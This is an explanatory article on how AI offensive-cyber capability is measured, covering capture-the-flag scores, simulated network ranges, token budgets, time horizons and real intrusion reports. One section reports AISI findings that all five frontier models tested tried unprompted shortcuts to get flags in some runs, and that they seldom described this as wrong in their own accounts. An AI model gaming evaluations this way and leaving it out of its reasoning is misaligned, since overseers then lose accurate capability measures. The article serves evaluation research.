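# From capture-the-flag scores to claims about AI cyberattacks

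## What evidence is used to say that AI can carry out cyberattacks?

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system, disrupt it or take data from it without the owner's permission. People used to do nearly all of the thinking in such attacks and used software tools for the repetitive parts. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now write code, run those tools and respond to the results. AI companies, government institutes and academics have been studying how much of an attack a model can carry out. Their evidence ranges from hacking exercises to forensic work after real break-ins.

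One of the strongest test results so far came on 1 December 2026 from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every run they completed. The network had reasonable security and no deliberately planted way in. No human helped the models, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit such work.

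A month earlier the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that deals with computer security, had issued a warning about critical infrastructure, meaning services such as power, water, health care and finance whose loss would seriously harm a country. According to the headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief*, the UK faces AI-powered attacks on such services within two years. The forecast underneath was more exact. As Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported, the agency thought it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British infrastructure by 2028. (Ransomware locks up a victim's data until the victim pays.)

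The NCSC cannot have relied on a test that AISI had not yet published. Still, anyone who reads the two together will take the test as support for the NCSC's claim, which it is only if the result carries over to real attacks. The simulated company did commercial research and had no pumps or turbines. Its software blocked some actions automatically, but nobody was on duty to respond to alarms. No criminal had chosen it as a target. The differences between this result and an attack that causes a power cut mostly involve people, organisations and machinery, and have comparatively little to do with the model.

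### An ordinary intrusion, stage by stage

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using one to make a system do what its owner did not intend. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about and so has no fix for. Many intruders don't use zero-days, though these get much of the publicity. *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, by Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, cites industry reports in which attackers frequently get in through publicly known flaws, stolen passwords, or phishing, which means tricking someone with a message.

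Security people call the ordered stages of an intrusion the attack chain. A well-known version, the Cyber Kill Chain, has seven stages, and a simpler version has six.

A cyberattack starts with gathering information. In a targeted attack, a person or small team works out who works at the organisation, which suppliers it uses and which of its machines can be reached from the internet. Criminals without a particular target scan thousands of addresses to see what they can find. Organisations can't really stop outsiders from looking, but they can reduce what is visible. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), therefore first advises organisations to limit what they expose to the internet.

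The attackers may break in themselves or buy access from a specialist, since some brokers in the ransomware trade break in and sell the access. Installing patches promptly and using multi-factor authentication keep many of them out. Missotten and colleagues cite an average of five days in 2023 between the release of a fix and the first exploitation of the flaw it repairs, so monthly patching was too slow well before the current models existed.

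An attacker who gets in this way often has only an ordinary employee's rights. Gaining privileges means turning those into an administrator's rights, which has usually taken a skilled operator searching by hand for carelessly stored passwords and overly broad permissions. The standard defence is to give every account only the access it needs. Once the operator has an administrator's rights, they move between machines towards whatever is valuable, mapping an unfamiliar network as they go. This stage seems to take most of the work. A 2016 industry study that Missotten and colleagues cite put it at about 80% of attackers' working time, though that figure is old and should be treated as rough. Internal barriers between parts of the network slow this stage down.

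Intruders need to stay unnoticed at every stage of an attack. Skilled ones favour the administrative tools already on the victim's machines, because their use looks like normal work. Defenders rely on logs, alarms and, above all, staff who act on the alarms. CISA's own testers attacked two consenting organisations at the same time, a government services body and a water company, and got into both. Staff at the water company began pulling affected machines off the network within minutes, while nobody at the government body acted on the alerts. Accounts differ on what happened next. According to Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, the quick isolation stopped the testers from going further. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), they eventually took over the central account system at both organisations. Whether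 the fast response ended the attack or only delayed it makes a large difference to any guess about how an AI would fare against the same defenders.

The last stage of an attack is achieving its aim. This may be copying files, which an intelligence service then needs analysts to read, or launching ransomware, which a criminal group can buy ready-made. Damaging equipment is harder. Office computers, email and databases are information technology (IT), while the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and breakers are operational technology (OT). *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) describes one common type of OT, the programmable logic controller, which energy, water and farming businesses use to run pumps and monitor processes. An intruder who controls every office account at a water company may still have no route to the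 pumps, and may not know what to do with them if they get there. Separate networks, mechanical safety devices and engineers who can run the plant by hand all make damage harder to cause.

### What an observer actually sees

Claims about AI and hacking often rely on five kinds of evidence. They differ in which part of this chain was observed.

| Evidence | What an observer sees directly | What the observer does not see |
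|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag (CTF) scores | Whether a model retrieves a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately flawed system | Whether it can join many such steps together |
| Cyber ranges | How far a model gets along an attack chain in a simulated network of several machines | Real staff, real clutter and, usually, anyone fighting back |
| Vulnerabilities found in real software | A genuine flaw, which the maker can confirm | Whether anyone could use it against a particular organisation |
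| Reports of real intrusions | Traces on victims' machines or in an AI company's records | The exact split of work between human and AI; attacks nobody noticed |
| Agents acting on live networks | What an AI system did to somebody's actual computers | How it would do against a prepared target |

AISI notes that even expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. Ranges were meant to test these longer sequences, but the earlier ones AISI used were small, undefended networks where the model started with a foothold. A model could therefore finish one without carrying out the first two stages of the attack chain or having to avoid detection.

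Discoveries of vulnerabilities in real software have a different weakness as evidence, because they don't show whether attackers are using them. Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, said in November 2026 that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and credited AI with speeding up both the finding and the fixing. Martin reported at the time that officials had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. But the agency said that none of the weaknesses involved were new, so the rise can't simply be attributed to criminals exploiting the recent discoveries.

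Some evidence comes from AI agents on live networks, where the target is certainly real. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes how models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations in summer 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys, so this is good evidence about poorly secured systems but little evidence about well-secured ones.

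### From a score to serious harm

Writers on this subject often run five statements together:

1. The model solved this task.
2. The model has this skill.
3. The model can attack a real network.
4. Real attackers use it to do so.
5. Serious harm will follow.

Each claim in the list can be true while the next is false, so inferring the next one requires an additional premise.

Solving a task is evidence of a broader skill only if the success did not depend on something peculiar to that task. Missotten and colleagues doubt this for CTFs, because the challenges are deliberately flawed and contain hints, and their published solutions can end up in a model's training data. The objection applies less to Zero Energy, because AISI planted no route for the models to find. However, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a misconfigured router gave the models a better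 starting position than AISI intended. Tests can also underestimate a model, which may have a skill but fail to show it when given a small budget or poor tools.

The move from a skill to a real network needs transfer, the extent to which success in a test predicts success against real targets. It also needs the model to be good enough at every stage the attack requires, and skills are uneven. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* has the model near-perfect on simulated network attacks but at about half on evasion, with no success against fully hardened targets. Some made-up numbers show what a weak stage does. Suppose a model gets through each of five stages 95% of the time and stays unnoticed half the time. If the stages were independent, it would complete about 0.95⁵ × 0.5, or 39%, of its attacks. For an attacker who must get into one particular power station, that is a serious limit. For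 one who will take any victim, ten attempts at similar targets give a better than 99% chance of at least one success. (Real stages are not independent, and a noisy failure can warn the next target, so the arithmetic is only a sketch.)

Real networks are not always harder to attack than simulated ones. The government body that CISA tested had default passwords on a web application, according to IntelFusions, and nobody was responding to its alarms. AISI's range lacked the old, half-forgotten systems that most organisations have. Operational capability, the ability to complete an attack on a real, defended target and achieve the attacker's aim, therefore depends heavily on the target.

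The next premise is that attackers can get hold of the model and find it worth using. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's central complaint in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) was that tests measured what models could do, but not whether attackers would adopt them or what impact would result. By late 2026, it is clear that attackers use AI. CISA has responded to "numerous incidents" in which intruders used agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let AI agents automate stages of an attack. (The alert calls the agents "super intelligence" only because an executive order makes US agencies use that term for AI.) Martin reports that the NCSC attributes the trend largely to freely available frameworks running on cheap open models or illegally resold access. Those are not the models that AISI tested with the safeguards off, so criminals may be using different AIs from the ones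 that can break into a hardened network.

To cause serious harm, an attack must also reach something that matters, defenders must fail to contain it, and the damage must exceed what the same attackers would have done anyway. Warnings about infrastructure are easy to misread as evidence of such harm. In August 2026, US agencies described an "active threat" to industrial controllers, but the activity Greig reported was reconnaissance and the development of AI-generated attack scripts. The agencies said that physical damage *could* follow. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) quotes a 5 December FBI warning of AI-enabled campaigns across several critical infrastructure sectors, "including government and law enforcement". Breaching one of those sectors can mean stealing files from an office. Similarly, the NCSC's forecast for 2028 is about what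 attackers will use and against whom, so it would come true if AI-powered ransomware locked a water company's billing system without interrupting the water supply. Horne's talk of lights going out is a prediction of harm, which needs separate evidence.

Some evidence comes from real attacks instead of tests. If an investigator finds that an AI agent broke into a company, that shows the agent can attack at least one real network, whatever its test scores. The remaining uncertainty is how much of the work the agent did and how much its user did.

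### Acting alone and helping a person

"AI can carry out cyberattacks" can mean that an AI system completes an attack autonomously after someone gives it a goal, or that it gives people uplift by helping them do more than they could without it. OpenAI's safety framework includes autonomy in its "Critical" threshold, which a model reaches if it can produce working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or can plan and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. A model could fall well short of that threshold and still provide substantial uplift, for instance by doing the tedious work of mapping a network while a human makes the decisions.

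How much AI tools help attackers depends on the attackers' skill. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, quotes the FBI as saying that Artex, the best-known of the attack frameworks, enables people "with minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations against many targets at once. The NCSC thinks the tools offer nothing the typical attacker could not already get. These claims could both be true, since a novice may gain new abilities while a practised intruder mainly saves time. Greig also reports Canadian cases in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target. Experienced, state-backed Chinese groups have adopted Artex as well.

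Testing an AI on its own does not measure how much it would help a human attacker. AISI did not measure this help, known as uplift, for the two models it tested, and it acknowledged that a person steering the agent could improve the results. To measure uplift properly, researchers have to give comparable people the same task with and without the AI, and include both beginners and professionals.

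## What does a capture-the-flag score measure?

Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), which come from hacking competitions between people, are the usual way to test how well an AI can hack without human help. Anyone who returns the hidden flag has presumably exploited the flaw that the organisers planted, so nobody needs to judge the quality of the work. This makes CTFs easy to grade, which is a large part of why AI companies and government testers use them so much.

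Capture-the-flag challenges are usually separate puzzles, but in attack-and-defence contests each side protects its own systems while trying to break into the other's. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, found that leading models scored about 70% on written questions about security but only 20% to 40% in attack-and-defence contests. A model can evidently know about hacking without being able to do it well. Separate puzzles fall somewhere between these two tests, since the model has to do real technical work but has no opponent.

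### One run, from the task description to the flag

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is one of the best-known public sets, with 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. The challenges cover cryptography, web security, forensics, exploitation, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and a miscellaneous category.

In one of them, the target is a login page that uses one-time passwords. The model receives a copy of the site's files, with a dummy flag in place of the real one. The real flag is on a server that the model can reach only over the network. To get it, the model has to find two mistakes in the files and then exploit them on the server.

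A model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and memory. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a computer with standard security tools and returns the output, and the model writes its next command. This continues until the model submits the right flag or uses up its allowance. The task description includes information that real attackers often don't have, such as which machine to look at and that there is something to find.

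Zhang and colleagues gave each model only one attempt at each challenge, with at most 15 steps, and the scaffold kept only the last three steps in memory. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 challenges (17.5%).

Cybench measures a challenge's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the original competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without step-by-step guidance, no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. A typical professional would need much longer than the fastest team, and times from different competitions are only roughly comparable.

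AISI grades its tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them, and keeps the tasks private. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI ran 71 of them. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, a cap called the token budget. Tokens are the short chunks of text that models read and write. The model was told whether each flag it submitted was right and could keep trying if it was wrong, but it got no hints about its progress.

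The meaning of a percentage score can depend on how repeated attempts are counted. AISI usually reports the average success rate over five attempts, while *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) counts a Cybench challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If a model had a 10% chance of solving each challenge on any one attempt, its average success rate would be about 10%, but its any-of-ten score would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The average estimates how likely a single run is to succeed, while the any-of-ten score is more relevant to a patient attacker who can fail nine times without alerting anyone.

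### The latest scores

Scores have risen a great deal since 2024. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best Cybench result rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the success rate on its apprentice-level tasks went from under 9% in late 2023 to about 50% two years later.

No model had solved an expert-level task before April 2025, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on them in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In a slightly later comparison, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The table combines the later results with the make-up of a 70-task subset of the full 96-task suite, taken from AISI's *How Far Behind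 the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Level | What a person would typically need | Tasks in the subset | Best result in the later comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little security experience | 18 | All solved |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 | All solved |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 | 99% |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 | 71.4% |

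The lower three levels are therefore nearly useless for ranking the best models. At the expert level, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is within the margin of error. The percentages are consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each, which would mean the two models differ by only three successful runs out of 105. The expert tasks still distinguish both models from GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%).

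CTFs remain useful for tracking weaker models, including open models that anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. This matters because many of the attackers now using AI rely on cheap open models, according to the NCSC.

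A weak model's score shows little about what stronger models can do. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* lists scores between 17% and 27% on Cybench for several open models, even with ten attempts, and attributes this to the "current limitations of frontier LLMs". But the leading closed models had already reached about 80% on Cybench, so the low scores reflected those particular models and how the testers ran them.

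### Why a score can be too low

A model can fail a task it is able to solve, for example because it refuses to try. On some Cybench challenges, the open model gpt-oss-120b gave general advice without carrying out the steps, which counts as a failure. AISI reduces this problem by switching off some safety filters during tests (*Incident Report*, 2026). When the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI tried again a few times.

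The scaffold can make a much bigger difference. Testers call getting the best performance out of a model "elicitation", and in two well-known cases from 2024, better elicitation raised scores sharply. Google's Project Naptime gave models some of the tools that human vulnerability researchers use, such as a debugger, and let them try repeatedly. The top score on one group of tests in Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark rose from 5% to 100%. Later that year Palisade Research, a non-profit, reached 95% on InterCode-CTF, where earlier teams had reported 29% and 72%. Its scaffold was simple, with good prompts, ordinary tools and several attempts.

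The InterCode tasks are easy. They come from a contest for high school students, and Zhang and colleagues note that they took their authors an average of 3.5 minutes to solve. The earlier teams had also used different models, so the scaffold doesn't account for all of the improvement. Still, 29% proved within the year to be far below what AI could do on those tasks.

More tools don't always help. When Zhang and colleagues gave models a more flexible terminal and counted the best of three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 17.5% to 20%, while GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that matching the scaffold to the model changed results in attack-and-defence contests by a factor of up to 2.6. A tester who tries only one scaffold can therefore get the ranking of two models wrong, as well as their scores.

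AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, which raised the model's success rate on AISI's own tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate. Two weeks is a fairly modest effort, and a highly motivated attacker could spend longer.

Small token budgets also hide capability. Until late 2025 this didn't matter much, because models tended to get stuck early and extra tokens were mostly wasted. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with Irregular, found that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

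The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens and might solve 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over five points for each of the roughly 4.6 doublings. A tester who stopped at 2 million tokens might call this model harmless.

Larger token budgets are not very expensive for an attacker. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. Testers pay more because they run many tasks several times each, while an attacker may need only one success.

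Even 50 million tokens may be too few. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they tested on the CTFs were still improving at that cap. They counted a model as still improving if it gained as little as one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens, so this result alone doesn't establish that a higher cap would bring big gains. It does mean the published scores are lower bounds for that setup.

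Token caps also distort scores most on long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week of work. With a fixed cap, the model gets a full attempt at the short tasks but runs out of tokens on the long ones. It then looks incapable of long tasks, though it may only have needed more tokens.

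### Why a score can be too high

One doubt that Missotten and colleagues raised about CTFs is that a model may have seen the published solution to a public challenge during training. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit this by choosing recent competitions. Nearly half of their challenges date from after December 2023, when the training data ended for all but one of the models they tested.

They also describe a suspicious result on another benchmark, which took its challenges from a university competition. A version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but got no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. Memorised solutions seem a more likely cause than harder finals in 2023, because a difference in difficulty is hard to accept as the explanation for a fall from above the median to zero.

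Cybench has the same problem. Its challenges and solution scripts have been public since 2024, so the 82% score from November 2025 is a less trustworthy measure of skill than the 17.5% from the original study. Some of the rise is real, though. On Irregular's hardest challenges, which it keeps private, leading models' scores rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes this increase to better scaffolds as well as better models.

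Public solutions don't guarantee a high score either. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten challenges with published solutions, and filtered known solutions out of the models' web searches. They gave partial credit for intermediate steps, and the best model completed 35% of them on average. In preliminary tests no model had got the final flag in any challenge, so ordinary scoring would have given every model zero. The study left out models above a certain price, so it is weak evidence about the best systems. It is better evidence that a solved-or-unsolved score can miss partial progress, which could be enough to help a human attacker.

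The other way to get an undeserved flag is to take a shortcut. A flag is supposed to prove that the solver got past the flaw, and the proof fails if the model reached it by a route that the rules prohibited. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, covers five models, and all of them attempted such shortcuts in some runs. Nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

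| Model | Runs with an attempted shortcut |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures count attempts to cheat, including failed ones. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability scores, and to the best of their knowledge no successful shortcut has inflated a published result. The number of attempts may be higher than the table shows, because AISI counted them with an automated monitor that can miss cases. AISI doesn't use the word "cheating" to imply that the models meant to deceive anyone. It found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat.

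If every detected attempt by GPT-5.4 had succeeded and nobody had checked, its success rate would have been at most about 14 percentage points too high. An error of that size is far too small to explain a rise from zero to around 70% on expert tasks. But it could reverse the order of two similar models, so a score from a tester who doesn't read transcripts deserves less trust.

Testers can't solve this by asking the model what it did. In AISI's experiments, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half of the time, and the reasoning they wrote while working often didn't mention it. Correcting the score afterwards is awkward too, because counting a run with a shortcut as a failure makes the score too low for a model that could have solved the task honestly.

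### From a percentage to a time horizon

A percentage means little to someone who hasn't seen the tasks, so AISI also estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time human experts take to do it. The method comes from METR, a non-profit that uses it for software tasks.

AISI starts by giving each task a human completion time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. It then runs the model on every task and fits a curve to the results, with success becoming less likely as tasks get longer. In its simplest form the curve is:

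p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / t₅₀)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, t₅₀ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b controls how steeply that chance falls as t increases. AISI usually quotes the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success, which is t₈₀ = t₅₀ × 0.25^(1/b).

For example, AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This means the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks were like AISI's and the model had a budget of 2.5 million tokens. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes. If b were 1 (a made-up value), the same model would have a 50% horizon of 64 minutes. Quoting a horizon without its success rate can therefore make a model sound several times more or less capable.

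In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, using models since late 2024, when systems that reason at length before answering began to appear. The earlier estimate, in *Frontier AI Trends Report*, used models going back to early 2023, so part of the revision may come from leaving out the slower years.

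Different doubling times soon lead to very different horizons. A 16-minute horizon that doubles every 8 months reaches 16 × 2^(12/8), or about 45 minutes, after a year. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it reaches 16 × 2^(12/4.7), or about 94 minutes. After two years, it would be about two hours at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster one.

Some independent evidence supports the faster rate. AISI's estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model it left out, and its estimate for METR's software tasks was 4.2 months. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, a separate analysis of five cyber benchmarks, found a doubling time of about 5 months.

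The two estimates agree much less on the horizon itself. The separate analysis covered models up to the generation of OpenAI's o3 and gave the best of them a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, while AISI's figure for mid-2025 was over an hour. The two used different tasks and setups, and those choices evidently matter a lot. A claim that horizons are growing fast is therefore better supported than a claim that AI can now do tasks of a particular length.

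The newest models are also too capable for this method to measure precisely. Only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more, few of these have human timings, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well after AISI removed the token cap. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, AISI needs tasks that the model fails. Without enough of these, it can tell that the horizon is long but not how long. Both models were well above the 4.7-month trend, and AISI did not know whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

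AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens partly so that they fail often enough to measure. When it later estimated horizons at 50 million tokens, the estimate for the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is longer than the longest task AISI had described, so it seems to be extrapolated beyond the data.

The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the same ratio applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months, though the two estimates cover different periods. The measured rate of progress therefore depends partly on the tester's budget. AISI's *Blog* lists no newer time-horizon estimate up to late October 2026.

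### Why the trend is no forecast of attacks

AISI says that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Progress could speed up or slow down. Results also vary a lot around the average, and newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

Even a perfect forecast of time horizons would not predict the number of attacks. The horizon measures the length of self-contained puzzles with a planted flaw and no defender watching. The number of attacks depends on how many people want to attack, which models they can get, how well their targets are defended and whether the attack pays, so it need not double when the horizon does.

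The relationship could be very uneven. Suppose most criminals get in with stolen passwords and old, unpatched flaws. A model that can handle one-hour tasks may already be good enough for them, and raising its horizon to ten hours would change little. But if some valuable type of target requires a step that takes an expert ten hours, the same improvement could suddenly put it within reach. Nobody can tell from a smooth curve of horizons which situation applies.

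The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC saw in autumn 2026 looks more like the first situation, because the attackers used known weaknesses and didn't need a model that could solve AISI's twelve-hour task.

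## Does skill on single challenges carry over to whole networks?

The models that score best on CTFs also tend to get furthest through a simulated company network, but a moderate lead on CTFs can come with a much larger lead on the network. GPT-5.4 solved about half of AISI's expert-level CTFs but didn't complete AISI's best-known simulated network attack in any of ten runs. Mythos Preview solved about 70% of the CTFs and completed the attack in three of ten runs.

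### The Last Ones

AISI calls this cyber range "The Last Ones" and describes it as a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets, with a 32-step attack that runs from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Experts built the range and placed vulnerabilities along the route. The model starts with access to the network but, according to The Decoder, has no login credentials. It has to find flaws, steal credentials and move from machine to machine.

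AISI stops each run at 100 million tokens, twice its usual cap for a CTF. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. An earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, gave 14 hours, so both estimates are rough.

That paper compared seven models dating from August 2024 to February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the model. The best single run reached step 22.

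Two months later Mythos Preview became the first model to finish.

| Model | Tokens per run | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 steps on average, no complete runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 steps on average, 3 of 10 runs complete |
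| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 100 million | 3 of 10 runs complete |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 100 million | 6 of 10 runs complete |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives GPT-5.5's figure as 2 of 10, and AISI later gave it as 3 of 10. The later version of Mythos Preview, which was not a new release, also completed AISI's other range, an industrial one called Cooling Tower. A model's abilities can therefore change noticeably under the same name.

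### Thirty-two steps in a row

Small error rates compound over a long attack. If each of the 32 steps independently has the same chance p of success, and one failure ends the run, the chance of completing the attack is p³². A 30% chance of completion requires p to be 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3%, and a 60% chance requires about 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step therefore doubles the chance of completing the attack.

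This helps explain why results on a range can jump when scores on single tasks have risen only slightly. But the failure rate per step falls from 3.7% to 1.6%, so the better model makes fewer than half as many fatal mistakes, and it is a little misleading to call the improvement small.

The steps vary in difficulty. The run that reached step 22 completed about 69% of the steps, but by the paper's estimate, those steps account for only about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need. That is an average of about 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and about 48 minutes for each of the last ten.

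Mythos Preview's unsuccessful runs are consistent with this. If every step had a 96.3% chance of success, a failed run would complete about 12 steps on average. The model averaged 22 steps across all ten runs, three of which were complete, so its seven failures must have averaged about 18. Seven runs are too few to prove much, but the model seems to have been fairly reliable early on and to have got stuck at a few difficult steps later.

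The steps are also not independent. A password stolen at one step may open several machines later, and a model that misunderstands the network early on may waste the rest of its run. All the steps share one token budget, so using many tokens early leaves fewer for later steps. A failed action rarely ends the run, because the model can try something else until its tokens run out.

The 96.3% is still correct as an average (a geometric mean) of the chances of passing each step once the model has reached it, but it can mislead when used to predict results on another network. If every step had the same chance, going from 32 steps to 64 would cut complete runs from 30% to 9%. But if 30 of the 32 steps were nearly certain and the other two had a 55% chance each, the model would also complete about 30% of runs, and adding 32 more easy steps would hardly change that. Doubling the number of complete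 runs would then require raising the chance of passing each hard step from 55% to about 77%, a big improvement in specific skills. The published totals are consistent with both explanations.

### Ten runs, and an attacker who can keep trying

Luck can also change the results of ten runs considerably. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10, and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. If two versions of a model each had a 45% chance of success per run, their results would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of ten-run comparisons. The later version of Mythos Preview is probably better than the earlier one, since it also completed Cooling Tower, but the evidence that it is twice as good is weak.

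This uncertainty doesn't matter much for some attackers. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent tries, and a 97% chance in ten. Even at 11%, the bottom of the interval, the chance in ten tries is 69%. A run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85, so ten tries would cost about $850.

All of this assumes that failing costs nothing except tokens. Suppose instead that defenders notice half of the failed attempts and lock the attacker out for good. A model with a 30% success rate then gets in eventually with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%, however much its user is willing to spend. With a 60% success rate the figure is 75%. Being watched takes away most of the benefit of cheap retries, and it hurts an unreliable attacker more than a reliable one. (Defenders could also catch an attempt that was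 going to succeed, which would lower both numbers.)

### What the range leaves out

AISI says that The Last Ones, a cyber range, has no active defenders or defensive tools and does not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. A model can make many conspicuous attempts and lose only the tokens it uses on them. The range also starts after the first break-in. AISI therefore limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended networks where someone has already gained access.

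How much these omissions matter depends on the victim. The government body that CISA tested was fairly similar to the range in this respect, but a score on The Last Ones doesn't measure how well a model would cope with staff as quick as the water company's.

*Autonomous Adversary* (May 2026) gives some reason to think that defenders could spot AI agents. It found that fully autonomous agents were often unreliable, especially at handling stolen credentials, and that they left the kinds of traces that standard monitoring products look for. It did not measure how often those products would raise a useful alarm, leaving that to later work. In one exercise on a copy of its own systems, AISI found that a basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the agents' activity, so buying a detection tool is evidently not enough by itself.

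### Adding security controls

AISI's Zero Energy range includes some of the missing defences. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and the NCSC helped review the design. Zorz lists protections including single sign-on, a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine that blocks suspicious actions. The network has three parts, for corporate systems, management and research. The model's only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research part.

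| Model | Complete runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
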